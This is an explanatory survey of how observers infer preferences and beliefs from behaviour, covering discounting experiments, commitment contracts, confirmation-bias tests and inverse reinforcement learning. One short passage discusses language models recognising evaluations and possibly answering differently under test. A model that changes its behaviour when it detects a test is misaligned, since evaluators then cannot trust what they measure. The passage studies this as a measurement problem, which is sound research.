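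The table gives the distance to x at which four invented agents are indifferent between the squares. The hyperbolic agent values y half as much as x, and the others value it 48% as much.

| Agent | y at 0 steps | y at 1 step | y at 4 steps | y at 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 | 3.6 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
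| Perfectly patient, dislikes walking | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 |

The quasi-hyperbolic agent differs from the exponential one only when it can have y immediately. If y is even one step away, β reduces the value of both squares and cancels out. An experiment must therefore offer an immediate reward to detect this kind of present bias.

The agent in the last row doesn't discount, but each step reduces its payoff by 7.5% of the value of x. It behaves exactly like the exponential agent, and it would also be indifferent to the gamble at p = 0.48. In a maze, a longer delay also means a longer walk, so the experimenter cannot use this test to tell impatience from laziness. The experimenter could separate the two by making the agent wait behind a closed door, which adds delay without adding any walking.

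Changing the layout of the maze can also reveal a preference reversal. Suppose the hyperbolic agent starts 4 steps from y and 8 from x, and the two routes share their first 3 steps. At the start it prefers x, which is worth 1/9, to y, which is worth 1/10. At the fork, y is 1 step away and worth 1/4, while x is 5 steps away and worth 1/6, so a naive agent turns off to y. A passive observer would see the agent walk to y and might conclude that it had wanted y all along. If the experimenter moves the fork back to the start, the same agent goes all the way to x.

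### Choosing in advance

With people, experimenters usually vary dates instead of distances. Suppose someone is indifferent between 63 today and 100 tomorrow. This shows that tomorrow has a weight of 0.63 relative to today, but not how much of the discount comes from present bias. The experimenter then asks for a binding choice between an amount tomorrow and 100 the day after, and the person is indifferent at 90. Both payments are in the future, so the present-bias factor β cancels and the daily discount factor δ is 0.9. Since βδ = 0.63, β must be 0.7. Records of ordinary choices rarely include both comparisons.

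The calculation assumes that utility is linear in money, so that 100 is worth twice as much as 50. If utility is instead the square root of the amount, the same answers imply δ = 0.95 and β = 0.84. Curvature changes the size of the estimated bias but cannot create the reversal by itself, because β equals u(63)/u(90), which is below 1 for any utility function u that increases with money. This result assumes that money is as useful today as it will be tomorrow. Someone who is out of cash today and will be paid tomorrow could give the same answers without any present bias.

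Distrust is harder to rule out. Suppose a person discounts exponentially by 0.9 a day and believes that any payment not made on the spot has a 30% chance of never arriving. They weight tomorrow's payment at 0.7 × 0.9 and the following day's at 0.7 × 0.81, as would someone with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, so no set of questions about dated payments could distinguish the two.

Risk can affect these choices even when people know the odds. *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) gave people a choice between earlier and later payments and varied the chance that each would arrive. When the earlier payment was certain and the later one had an 80% chance, people favoured the earlier one. When the chances were 50% and 40%, they became more patient. Standard theory predicts no change, because the later payment was still four-fifths as likely to arrive as the earlier one.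 Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that people have a direct preference for certainty. If payment is certain only in the present, this preference will look like present bias.

### Experiments with money

Earlier experiments on time preference typically had people choose between dated payments from a list, and many participants appeared present-biased. Meier and Sprenger (2010), for example, found that about 45% of their participants were inconsistent over time and that 80% of the inconsistencies were toward present bias. Many of these experiments assumed linear utility and took little care to make later payments as convenient and reliable as earlier ones.

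Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, tried to correct both problems. They had 97 first- and second-year students at the University of California, San Diego, make 45 decisions each. In every decision, the student divided 100 tokens between an earlier and a later payment. The earlier payment was due the same day, in 1 week or in 5 weeks, and the later one 5, 10 or 14 weeks after that. A token was usually worth 20 cents at the later date and between 10 and 20 cents at the earlier one.

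Dividing the tokens reveals curvature because someone with linear utility will put every token wherever it is worth most, while someone whose utility flattens out will prefer to spread them. In the model, the logarithm of the ratio of the earlier payment to the later one is

[ln β × (1 if the earlier payment is today, otherwise 0) + k ln δ + ln(1 + r)] / (α − 1),

where k is now the delay in days, r is the interest earned by waiting and α measures curvature, with α = 1 meaning linear utility. In some versions of the model, Andreoni and Sprenger first adjust both payments for other spending. The response to the interest rate gives α, the response to the delay gives δ, and any extra shift when the earlier date is today gives β.

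To make all payments equally trustworthy, the experimenters sent them all to the student's locked campus mailbox, including those due the same day. Every student also received a $10 thank-you payment in two halves, one on each payment date, so even students who took all their other money on one date had two payments to collect. Students addressed their own envelopes and wrote the amounts and dates inside the flaps. They also received Andreoni's business card and a promise that he would deliver any missing payment by hand. In a survey, 97% of respondents said they trusted the payments to arrive.

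Andreoni and Sprenger estimated an annual discount rate of 30%, much lower than the rates above 100% that are common in such experiments. Their estimate of β, which measures present bias, was 1.004 with a standard error of 0.002, so on average the students were no less patient when the earlier payment was due that day. They estimated α, the exponent of the utility function, at 0.92. About 70% of the divisions put all the tokens on one date, and 36 students never split them, so utility over these sums was close to linear.

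The absence of present bias could mean that earlier experiments had measured distrust and inconvenience rather than present bias. The new format probably doesn't explain the result, because the same students also answered conventional lists of choices under the same payment arrangements and showed less present bias than people had in previous studies. But the use of mailboxes may explain it, because a cheque that arrives in a few hours is not quite immediate. As in the maze, even a short delay can hide a bias that applies only to the present moment.

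A deeper problem with using money is that people can borrow and save it. Suppose someone must choose between $100 today and $110 in a month, and can borrow on a credit card at 2% a month. However badly they want to spend $100 today, they should choose the $110, borrow $100 now, and repay $102 when the $110 arrives, which leaves them with an extra $8. Their choice therefore depends on the card's interest rate rather than their impatience. Andreoni and Sprenger accept that researchers should be surprised to find any present bias with money if participants have even modest access to cash or credit.

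People don't fully exploit these opportunities. Andreoni and Sprenger cite an experiment in which Coller and Williams told participants about outside interest rates and explained how to profit from them. This made the participants only slightly more patient. A person's choices over money therefore reflect an unknown mixture of their taste for early consumption, their access to credit and their failure to think about it.

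### Experiments with work

To avoid this problem, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, asked people to schedule tedious work, which nobody can borrow or save. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment and analysed the choices of 80. The tasks were copying a row of blurred Greek letters and completing four rows of Tetris, each of which took just under a minute. Everyone who finished the experiment received $100 at the end, so the schedule affected when they worked but not when they were paid.

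In Week 1, participants divided tasks between Weeks 2 and 3. In Week 2, they divided the tasks again, without seeing their earlier answers. For each task they put off, they had to do between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in Week 3, depending on the rate offered. Their responses to this rate showed how quickly the work became more burdensome as it piled up. Before every decision, they had to do ten tasks of each kind, so they always chose with fresh experience of the work and had to log on every week whatever they decided.

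In Week 1, participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to Week 2, but in Week 2 they chose only 24.1, about 9% fewer. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.89 for work, with a standard error of 0.03. Their estimates imply that someone who planned to do 25 tasks in each week would do about 21 or 22 on the day and leave the rest for later.

Seventy-five of the 80 participants also divided sums of $20 between dates three or six weeks apart. Those who chose money at once received cash on the spot, which answers the objection that a mailbox payment is not immediate. Even so, the estimate of β for money was 0.97 using all the choices and 0.99 using only the three-week delays. The same people were significantly more present-biased about work than about money.

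People's choices about money also did little to predict who was biased about work. The correlation between a person's β for work and their β for money was −0.05, although it was 0.24 when Augenblick and colleagues added data from later weeks and classified the same people only as biased or not. For work, they classified 56% of people as present-biased and 29% as future-biased, meaning that the latter chose more work on the day than they had planned. Random error would put some unbiased people in both groups, so some of the 56% may have no bias. The published 2015 version of *Working over Time* reports the same contrast between money and work.

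Work is also an imperfect measure of consumption. A participant with a busy Tuesday can drop other chores to make room for the tasks, just as someone short of money can borrow. People who agree to wait seven weeks for $100 may also be more patient than most. Someone who always wrongly expects next week to be quieter will keep postponing work even without a time preference for immediate ease.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, varied wages as well as dates. Over seven weeks, 100 participants stated how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on different future dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. The number varied little between future dates, as the quasi-hyperbolic model predicts. The model's present-bias parameter, β, was estimated at 0.83.

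Participants also predicted what they would choose when the time came. According to an abstract on Rabin's website, they understood only an estimated 9–18% of their own present bias. With a β of 0.83, they therefore expected to behave as if β were between about 0.97 and 0.98. Projection bias, the tendency to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones, also shifted the number of tasks they wanted by 4–12%. An experimenter who compares choices from before and after a tiring session could mistake this effect for a change in discounting.

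In most of these experiments, each decision had only a small chance of taking effect. In the study by Augenblick and colleagues, people made ten choices in Week 2, and each had a 9% chance of being the one they had to carry out. If people value certainty for its own sake, this could weaken the temptation the experiment is meant to measure. Reddinger (2025) tested this by asking workers to divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain. The experiments that implemented a randomly chosen decision may therefore have underestimated the bias.

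### Offering a commitment

The binding gym contract described earlier can also help distinguish the hyperbolic gym-goer, who values exercise but stays home, from the exponential one, who just likes owning the card. The table gives the value, as judged at the start, of buying this contract or an ordinary membership at the same price.

| Agent | Ordinary membership | Binding contract |
|---|---|---|
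| Naive hyperbolic, benefit 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic, benefit 30 | −1 | 1 |
| Exponential, likes the card, benefit 10 | 1 | −5.3 |
| Exponential, likes the card, benefit 16.7 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the gym sells only the contract, both hyperbolic agents buy it and the exponential agent with a benefit of 10 refuses. The exponential agent with a benefit of 16.7 would also just about accept, so the experimenter needs to offer an ordinary membership as well. Both exponential agents then choose the membership, because they lose nothing by keeping their options open. The sophisticated hyperbolic agent would pay up to 2 more for the contract than for the membership, and the naive one would pay nothing more.

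Paying for commitment is evidence of present bias, but refusing to pay doesn't show that a person is unbiased. They may not know about their bias, or they may want to be free to stay home when ill.

In Week 4 of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let people choose between commitment, which gave their advance plans a 90% chance of counting instead of their later choices, and flexibility, which gave the plans a 10% chance. When commitment was free, 47 of the 80 people chose it. When flexibility came with an extra 25 cents, 91% chose flexibility, and when commitment came with the 25 cents, 90% chose commitment.

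This is weak evidence that people wanted commitment. If all 80 had been indifferent and tossed a coin, 47 or more would have chosen it about one time in fourteen. The low price doesn't show that they were unbiased either. Those who took the commitment had earlier cut an average of 3.6 tasks from their planned work, putting off about three minutes of work for a week. Even someone who fully understood their bias might not pay 25 cents to prevent that.

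People's decisions about the free commitment are better evidence of impatience than the cuts in their work alone. Those who declined it had cut their planned work by only 0.9 tasks, and their β was not significantly different from 1, the value that indicates no present bias. Boredom or an unexpectedly busy week could explain why people reduced their work, but not why the same people later chose to bind themselves. Estimates of β for money did not significantly predict who would commit.

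In a larger experiment, reported in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered commitment contracts to 1,248 gym members. Many took a contract to go more often, and it increased their attendance. But about half of them also took a contract to go less often, which nobody with a present bias against exercise should want. Taking a contract had little relation to separate measures of time inconsistency, and information that made people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. Some people may accept a contract because they misjudge its value. A commitment test therefore needs either a contract in the opposite direction as a control or an earlier choice reversal by the same person.

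In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied both commitment and payments among about 2,000 American smartphone users over 12 weeks. Some could set limits on their own future screen time, which reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. Others received a temporary payment for using the apps less. Their use fell by 39% while the payment lasted and stayed lower afterwards, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Using a model that combined these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

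The payment had a lasting effect, so the model has to include habit. If the experimenters had assumed fixed tastes, they might have mistaken the lower use after the payment ended for greater patience. The 31% estimate therefore depends on how the model separates self-control from habit. The limits are more direct evidence of a self-control problem, because people who were content with their future use would have little reason to restrict it.

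### Changing how far ahead people look

An experimenter can also try to change the discounting itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) consider people who skip physiotherapy. One patient may heavily discount the eventual recovery, while another may find the exercises extremely unpleasant. Heavy discounting and a high burden lead to the same missed sessions but call for different kinds of help.

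In their framework, an AI system can either raise the person's γ for a time or reduce the burden of a session. To raise γ, it might guide the person through an exercise in which they imagine future events as if they were happening now. To reduce the burden, it might offer a badge or some other reward. The system has to learn which kind of help suits each person within tens or hundreds of interactions, before they give up, so Nofshin and colleagues use a very simple model in which the person moves along a chain of states towards a goal. If every session is certain to bring progress, the value of carrying on with m sessions left is

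γᵐG − b(1 + γ + ⋯ + γᵐ⁻¹),

where G is the value of the goal and b is the burden of each session.

An invented example shows how the two interventions can separate the explanations. Suppose that G is 10, four sessions remain and quitting is worth 0. Carrying on is worth −1.25 to the impatient patient, who has γ = 0.5 and b = 1, and −3.8 to the patient who hates the exercises, who has γ = 0.9 and b = 3, so both quit. Raising the impatient patient's γ to 0.8 makes carrying on worth 1.1, whereas halving the burden only raises its value to −0.3. For the other patient, halving the burden makes carrying on worth 1.4, but no increase in γ is enough, because even without discounting the total burden is 12 and the gain is 10.

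Timing matters too, because Nofshin and colleagues assume that each intervention lasts only one step. The impatient patient needs help with four sessions left and again with three. With two left, carrying on is worth 1 even at γ = 0.5, so the patient can finish alone. In one of their own examples, with a very short-sighted person and heavy sessions, the best plan is to intervene only once, by raising γ just before the goal. With light sessions, the best plan is to reduce the burden early on and do nothing at the last step.

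This method can identify the cause of a person's behaviour only if each intervention changes what it is supposed to change. Vividly imagining a healed shoulder might make someone more patient, but it might instead make a healed shoulder seem more attractive, which would raise G and leave γ unchanged. An experimenter could check by offering the same person an unrelated choice between earlier and later rewards. If they become more patient there as well, the exercise has probably changed their discounting. Nofshin and colleagues aim to find helpful interventions rather than recover preferences, so they need only a model that leads to the same interventions as the true one. They test their approach on simulated people and leave hyperbolic discounting for future work.

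### Choices by language models

Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between earlier and later rewards. Both models were less patient than human respondents, and GPT-3.5 chose the earlier reward almost regardless of the amounts. Both were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often describe the future without a future tense. In *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper on whether language models have coherent preferences, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o choices between a sum of money now and other sums later. A hyperbolic curve fitted its answers better than an exponential one.

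This is much weaker evidence about preferences than the evidence from the work experiments. The model neither receives the money nor waits for it, and its training data include much human writing about such choices, so it may be reproducing the pattern of human answers. A hyperbolic curve fitted to answers given on one occasion also doesn't show that the model would reverse its choice as the reward came near. The effect of language suggests that the answers depend on the wording of the question as well as on the amounts and dates.

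A better test would place the trade-off inside a task the model is carrying out. For example, a programming agent could make a quick repair now or do a longer one that saves work twenty steps later. The experimenter could vary both delays, ask the agent to plan in advance, and then let it revise the plan when the work is due. The test would still need controls, because the agent may prefer the quick repair if it expects to run out of time or thinks the user wants a fast answer.

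The model may also detect that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary use far better than chance. This makes it worth checking whether recognising a test changes a model's time preferences, though the finding does not show that it does. A model that recognises a standard question about discounting might give the answer it associates with a sensible person, or with a typical participant in an experiment. If so, asking more questions of the same kind would only measure that answer more precisely.

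An experimenter could present the same rewards and delays in an obvious questionnaire and in a realistic task, and check separately whether the model recognises each as a test. If its choices differ only when it recognises the test, the questionnaire is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. If its choices are the same in both, the experimenter still has to assume that the realistic task was convincing.

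## Can an intervention tell a mistaken belief from a different preference?

An agent that avoids an option may dislike it or may be wrong about its outcome. For example, a commuter might take the bus every day even though it takes 40 minutes and the train takes 30. The commuter may care only about travel time and mistakenly believe that the train takes 50 minutes, or may know the true time but dislike the train as much as 20 extra minutes of travel. Either way, the commuter considers the train 10 minutes worse than the bus. Watching for longer doesn't reveal which explanation is right, because a mistaken commuter never takes the train and so never finds out how fast it is.

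The table shows how much better the train seems to each commuter than the bus under several interventions.

| What the observer does | Mistaken commuter | Commuter who dislikes trains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | −10 |
| Pays 5 for each train journey | −5 | −5 |
| Tells them the true time | 10 | −10 |
| Raises the value of a minute from 1 to 6 | −60 | 40 |

Suppose one commuter takes the bus because she wrongly believes the train is slower, and another because he dislikes trains. Paying them to take the train doesn't distinguish them, because it makes the train more attractive by the same amount for both. Showing them the timetable does, but only if they trust it. A commuter who distrusts it would stay on the bus, just like one who dislikes trains. The observer could instead pay them for arriving early and fine them for arriving late, which makes each minute matter more. Both would then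 choose whichever they believe is faster, so their choices would reveal their beliefs. This works only if they value the money as the observer assumes. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result also applies to false beliefs, which can be part of the planner (the process that turns preferences into choices).

### A user who misreads outcomes

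The mistaken commuter could correct the error by taking the train once. But some errors persist despite experience because they affect how people take in the results, a case Biechy and colleagues analyse.

In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own fixed probability of success (a multi-armed bandit). The user doesn't know these probabilities and learns them by Thompson sampling. The user has a probability distribution over each option's possible success rates, draws one number at random from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest number. An unfamiliar option has a wide distribution, so it sometimes yields the highest number and the user tries it. After each outcome, the user updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. A biased user reasons just as soundly, but from a distorted record of what happened.

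The distortion can take two forms. A user with a *fixed distortion* records a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v, whatever they believe about the option. A user with *confirmation bias* records every success correctly but tends to overlook the failures of options they think well of. If this user expects an option to succeed with probability m, they record each failure correctly with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where C > 0 and p > 1. In one simulation, C is 1 and p is 2, so the user notices 25% of failures when they expect success with probability 50%, but only 1% when they expect it with probability 90%.

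If an option does well early on, a user with confirmation bias overlooks more of its failures, which raises their opinion of it further. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the user's initial beliefs about the other options, such a user has a positive probability of choosing an inferior option forever. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became locked into an option that succeeded only half the time. An observer who ignored the bias would conclude that the option suits these users.

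The observer in this model sees which options the user picks but not whether they succeed. Biechy and colleagues impose this restriction because a deployed AI system often can't see the real outcomes, and relying on the user's reports might reinforce the bias.

### Why choices don't reveal a fixed distortion

Suppose an option really succeeds with probability μ. A user with a fixed distortion records a success with probability

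ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

The table applies this formula to four options. The values in its second row come from Biechy and colleagues. The last row applies the formula here to the same options, using another pair of u and v that they tested.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Recorded rate if u = 0.75 and v = 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
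| Recorded rate if u = 0.30 and v = 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

An unbiased user in a different world, where the four options really do succeed at rates of 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36, might start with the same beliefs as the biased user of the second row. Neither has any records before the first round, so they choose each option with the same probability. If both choose option C, each records a success with probability 0.51, the biased user because of the distortion and the unbiased user because that is the true rate. Any given record is therefore equally likely for both. Two users with the same record have the same beliefs, so they choose each option with the same probability in the next round. Repeating this argument for each round, Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users produce every sequence of choices with exactly the same probability, however long the observer watches.

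Any method that guesses from choices alone must therefore call both users biased equally often. If it correctly calls the biased user biased 70% of the time, it also calls the unbiased user biased 70% of the time. An observer who initially thinks bias is 50% likely will still think so after any number of rounds. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, two kinds of trained classifier and an approximation of the best possible rule all had accuracies within 0.003 of 0.500. The theorem already guarantees this, so the simulations mainly confirm that the software is correct.

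The observer's ignorance does harm only under some distortions. With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, the options keep their ranking, so the user still comes to favour option C, and an observer who infers that C suits them best is right. With u = 0.30 and v = 0.80, the ranking reverses, so the user comes to favour option A, which is actually the worst, and the observer can't tell that anything is wrong.

The proof also requires that the observer doesn't know the real success rates. An observer who knew these rates (0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35) would expect an unbiased user to settle on C sooner than the user in the second row does, because the real gap between C and B is 0.10 and the recorded gap is only 0.06. Biechy and colleagues suggest that an observer might learn the rates by watching many users who face the same options, and then test only the few whose behaviour remains ambiguous. They add that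 this requires some restriction on how environments vary, because otherwise a biased population could look like an unbiased one in different environments.

### A run of forced failures

Biechy and colleagues detect confirmation bias by having the observer choose an option the user thinks well of and make it fail repeatedly. An unbiased user learns from the failures and abandons the option, while a user with confirmation bias overlooks most of them and stays with it.

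In the main simulation, the user starts with an expected success rate of 5/6, or 83%, for one option, and 33% and 38% for the two alternatives. The observer makes the user choose the favoured option 16 times in a row and makes it fail each time. Each failure the user records adds 1 to the denominator of the expected rate, and each success adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. An unbiased user ends with an expected rate of 5/22, or 23%, which is below both alternatives. A biased user who mistakes all 16 failures for successes ends with 21/22, or 95%. The observer then lets the user choose freely and classifies anyone who picks the option again as biased.

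After these 16 rounds, the observer classifies 95% of users correctly if the two types are equally common. Biechy and colleagues had proved only that 260 rounds would be enough, so their bound is very cautious. They also tested a version in which the user chooses freely and the option fails whenever the user picks it. This version took 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy, but unbiased users had an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1 because they soon chose something else. Biased users presumably had more failures than under forced choice, since they kept returning to the option.

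The users in this simulation are extremely biased. With C = 0.01 and p = 2, a user who expects success 83% of the time notices the first forced failure about once in 3,600 cases. For these initial beliefs and this accuracy, the theorem covers only values of C up to about 0.09, where the user notices the first failure about once in 400 cases. The simulations suggest that the test also works for much larger values. With C = 3, where the user notices the first failure about 8% of the time, the forced version needed 18 rounds and the free version 34. With C = 4, or about 11%, the forced version needed 24 rounds, but the free version didn't reach the target within 600. Noticing one failure lowers the user's opinion of the option, which makes the next failure easier to notice, so a moderately biased user soon starts to behave like an unbiased one.

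### What the test can and can't detect

The impossibility theorem shows that observation fails for the fixed distortion, but the successful test is for a different bias, confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues state that nobody yet knows whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. They therefore haven't proved for either bias that their test succeeds where observation fails.

Forced failures can also be useless against a fixed distortion. Suppose a user misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, so that v = 0. This user records every forced failure correctly, as an unbiased user does, so the observer cannot tell the two apart with any pattern of forced failures. A simple extension of the argument suggests that the observer could force successes instead, since the biased user would miss some of them and the unbiased user would not. If v is above 0, the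 biased user records some forced failures as successes, so the observer can in principle tell the users apart, but no theorem gives the number of rounds needed.

The test identifies a user's bias but not their reward, because knowing that someone overlooks failures doesn't show which option would serve them best. The test also assumes that users care only about success, so someone who notices every failure but keeps choosing the option out of loyalty or enjoyment would look biased. In the commuter example, a passenger who still takes the train after the observer has delayed it 16 times may have noticed the delays but like trains. To separate these explanations, the observer could ask users to predict the next outcome and reward them for accuracy. A loyal user would predict failure and choose the option anyway.

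No humans took part in the study, but Biechy and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model. When they gave it records of users' choices and asked which users were biased, its accuracy was between 0.488 and 0.507, no better than chance. When the records came from the test with forced choices, its accuracy reached only 0.68. Its confidence scores were more informative, at best ranking a random biased user above a random unbiased one 92% of the time. The scores therefore often contained enough information to separate the two groups, but the model used the wrong threshold to classify users.

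In another test, Qwen3-4B played the user. It read a history that made an option look good, then was told of a new outcome and had to report it. It reported every success correctly but misreported up to 35% of failures as successes, more often when its confidence was high. Biechy and colleagues regard this as close to their definition of confirmation bias. But it is much weaker than the bias in their main simulation, where users misread almost every failure. Their fitted value of C is 36, whereas the free version of the test stopped working at a value of 4. A false report also doesn't show that a model has formed a false belief.

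Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use, because people would become frustrated, lose trust or leave. They say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that safe studies need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that users can verify. They also call for randomised controls, since a person who abandons an option after many failures may be tired or annoyed rather than persuaded. The test would also mislead unbiased users. Someone who correctly believed that an option succeeds 83% of the time would end up believing that it succeeds 23% of the time, and the observer would have to correct that belief afterwards.

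### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

An observer who knows what a person is trying to do can infer the person's beliefs without deceiving them. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed an early method for inferring beliefs about a task's dynamics in this way. They assume that people are Boltzmann-rational given their beliefs. The method first takes a person's actions in tasks with known rewards and finds the beliefs that make those actions most probable. It then uses those beliefs to infer the person's reward in new tasks.

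Watching a person do one known task isn't enough to infer their beliefs. If they are trying to reach a certain square, the belief that every action leads straight there explains anything they do. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain how the person acts when heading for each one, which rules out such explanations. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting beliefs to outcomes that some action could actually produce. This improved the results when the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

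Reddy and colleagues report that learning the correct beliefs is usually too difficult when the rewards are unknown. In a simulated grid, their two-stage method recovered accurate rewards from users with false beliefs, while ordinary IRL inferred the wrong ones. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Other IRL models, such as the one in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), still infer an agent's ignorance along with its preferences.

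Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs that best explained their actions would have suited a slower game. For each command, the program then worked out where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would actually take it there. With this help, players crashed much less, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

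This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would benefit a player with slow reactions as well as one with false beliefs. Asking players to predict the craft's path without steering it would test their beliefs more directly.

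### When the observer is the one who is missing something

Sometimes the agent knows more than the observer. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If 25% of patients have low blood pressure and the records omit it, an observer using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time, when in fact they never make a mistake.

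Their method assumes that the experts are close to optimal and estimates how much information must be missing for that to be true. It first finds the single reward function that best explains all the recorded decisions. It then keeps that function fixed and adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each patient, using the smallest adjustments that explain the remaining decisions. The total size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing. In a simulated navigation task, the average size was 1.2 with one hidden yes-or-no fact and 2.7 with two independent hidden facts.

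Benac and colleagues also applied the method to records of how intensive-care doctors treated low blood pressure. They varied how much of each record the method could use.

| Information available to the method | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Decisions matched after adjustment | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
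| All recorded measurements | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

The adjustments shrank when the method received useful measurements but not when it received irrelevant ones, as they should if they measure missing information. But even with all the recorded measurements, ordinary IRL matched only 63% of decisions, and the method can't show why. The doctors may have noticed something at the bedside that nobody wrote down, or they may have differed in their habits or made mistakes. A separate adjustment for each patient can account for any of these, so the increase to 89% doesn't show that the doctors were right. Benac and colleagues say the choice of explanation depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors. An experiment could provide better grounds for choosing by giving several doctors the same written case. If they still prescribe different treatments, missing information can't be the reason.

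### Agents that are still learning

Many false beliefs disappear with experience. Someone new to a streaming service may watch several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and an observer who assumes every choice is informed will misread the early ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a learner's actions without seeing the rewards it receives.

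They first assume only that the agent is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average amount it loses per step by not acting optimally shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn which action is best, since guessing that it is the agent's latest action works almost as well as the agent's own choices. In general, the observer can't learn anything more. If the agent chooses the same action every time, the other actions may be worth just as much to it or nothing at all, and it has no regret in either case.

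The observer can learn more from an agent that makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on its current estimates, if those estimates converge to the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who computes the rewards from how often the agent takes each action overall will eventually get them right, up to a constant, because the agent's early mistakes make up an ever smaller share of the record.

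In an invented example, a viewer chooses thrillers half the time for the first 100 films and 80% of the time after that, so the true log-odds are 1.39. After 1,000 films, the overall share of thrillers is 77%, which gives estimated log-odds of 1.21. After 10,000 films, the share is 79.7% and the estimate is 1.37. That error is small, but few people watch 10,000 films. An observer who suspected that the viewer had been learning could discard the early choices and get a good estimate much sooner.

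In tasks with several states, the observer recovers the value of each action, Q, up to a constant in each state. The observer still can't tell how much of that value comes from immediate rewards and how much from later ones, as is the case with an agent that has finished learning. The result also assumes that the agent's estimates converge to the truth. The confirmation-biased user in Biechy and colleagues' model violates this assumption, because the user's errors can grow with experience. An observer who waited for this user to finish learning would only become more confident in the wrong answer.

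*Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* reports some small examples in which watching a person who is still learning allows better inference than watching someone whose behaviour is fixed. This might happen in a restaurant. A regular who always orders the soup reveals nothing about whether they like the fish, but a newcomer who tries the fish once and never orders it again has probably shown that they disliked it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave for future work what an observer could gain by influencing the learner's actions, which in the restaurant might mean offering the newcomer a free taste of each dish.

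### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such an observer can learn from past behaviour. They consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments to maximise the share of patients who recover. The system has correctly learned the effects of both treatments in its original setting, and the observer can see all its data. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take another drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level.

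In the original data, 40% of patients already have that blood pressure. All of them recover with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0. The data don't show what would happen to the other 60% if the drug changed their blood pressure, so the system could expect an overall recovery rate anywhere from 40% to 100% with treatment 1 and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit the data perfectly. Under one, the system expects rates of 80% with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. Under the other, it expects 40% and 80%, so it chooses treatment 0.

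They summarise this uncertainty as a range for the preference gap, which is how much better the system considers treatment 1. Here the gap could be negative or positive, from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice. The observer can predict the choice if the new conditions are common enough in the old data. For example, with the same recovery rates, treatment 1 would be better under any beliefs that fit the data if more than two thirds of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces.

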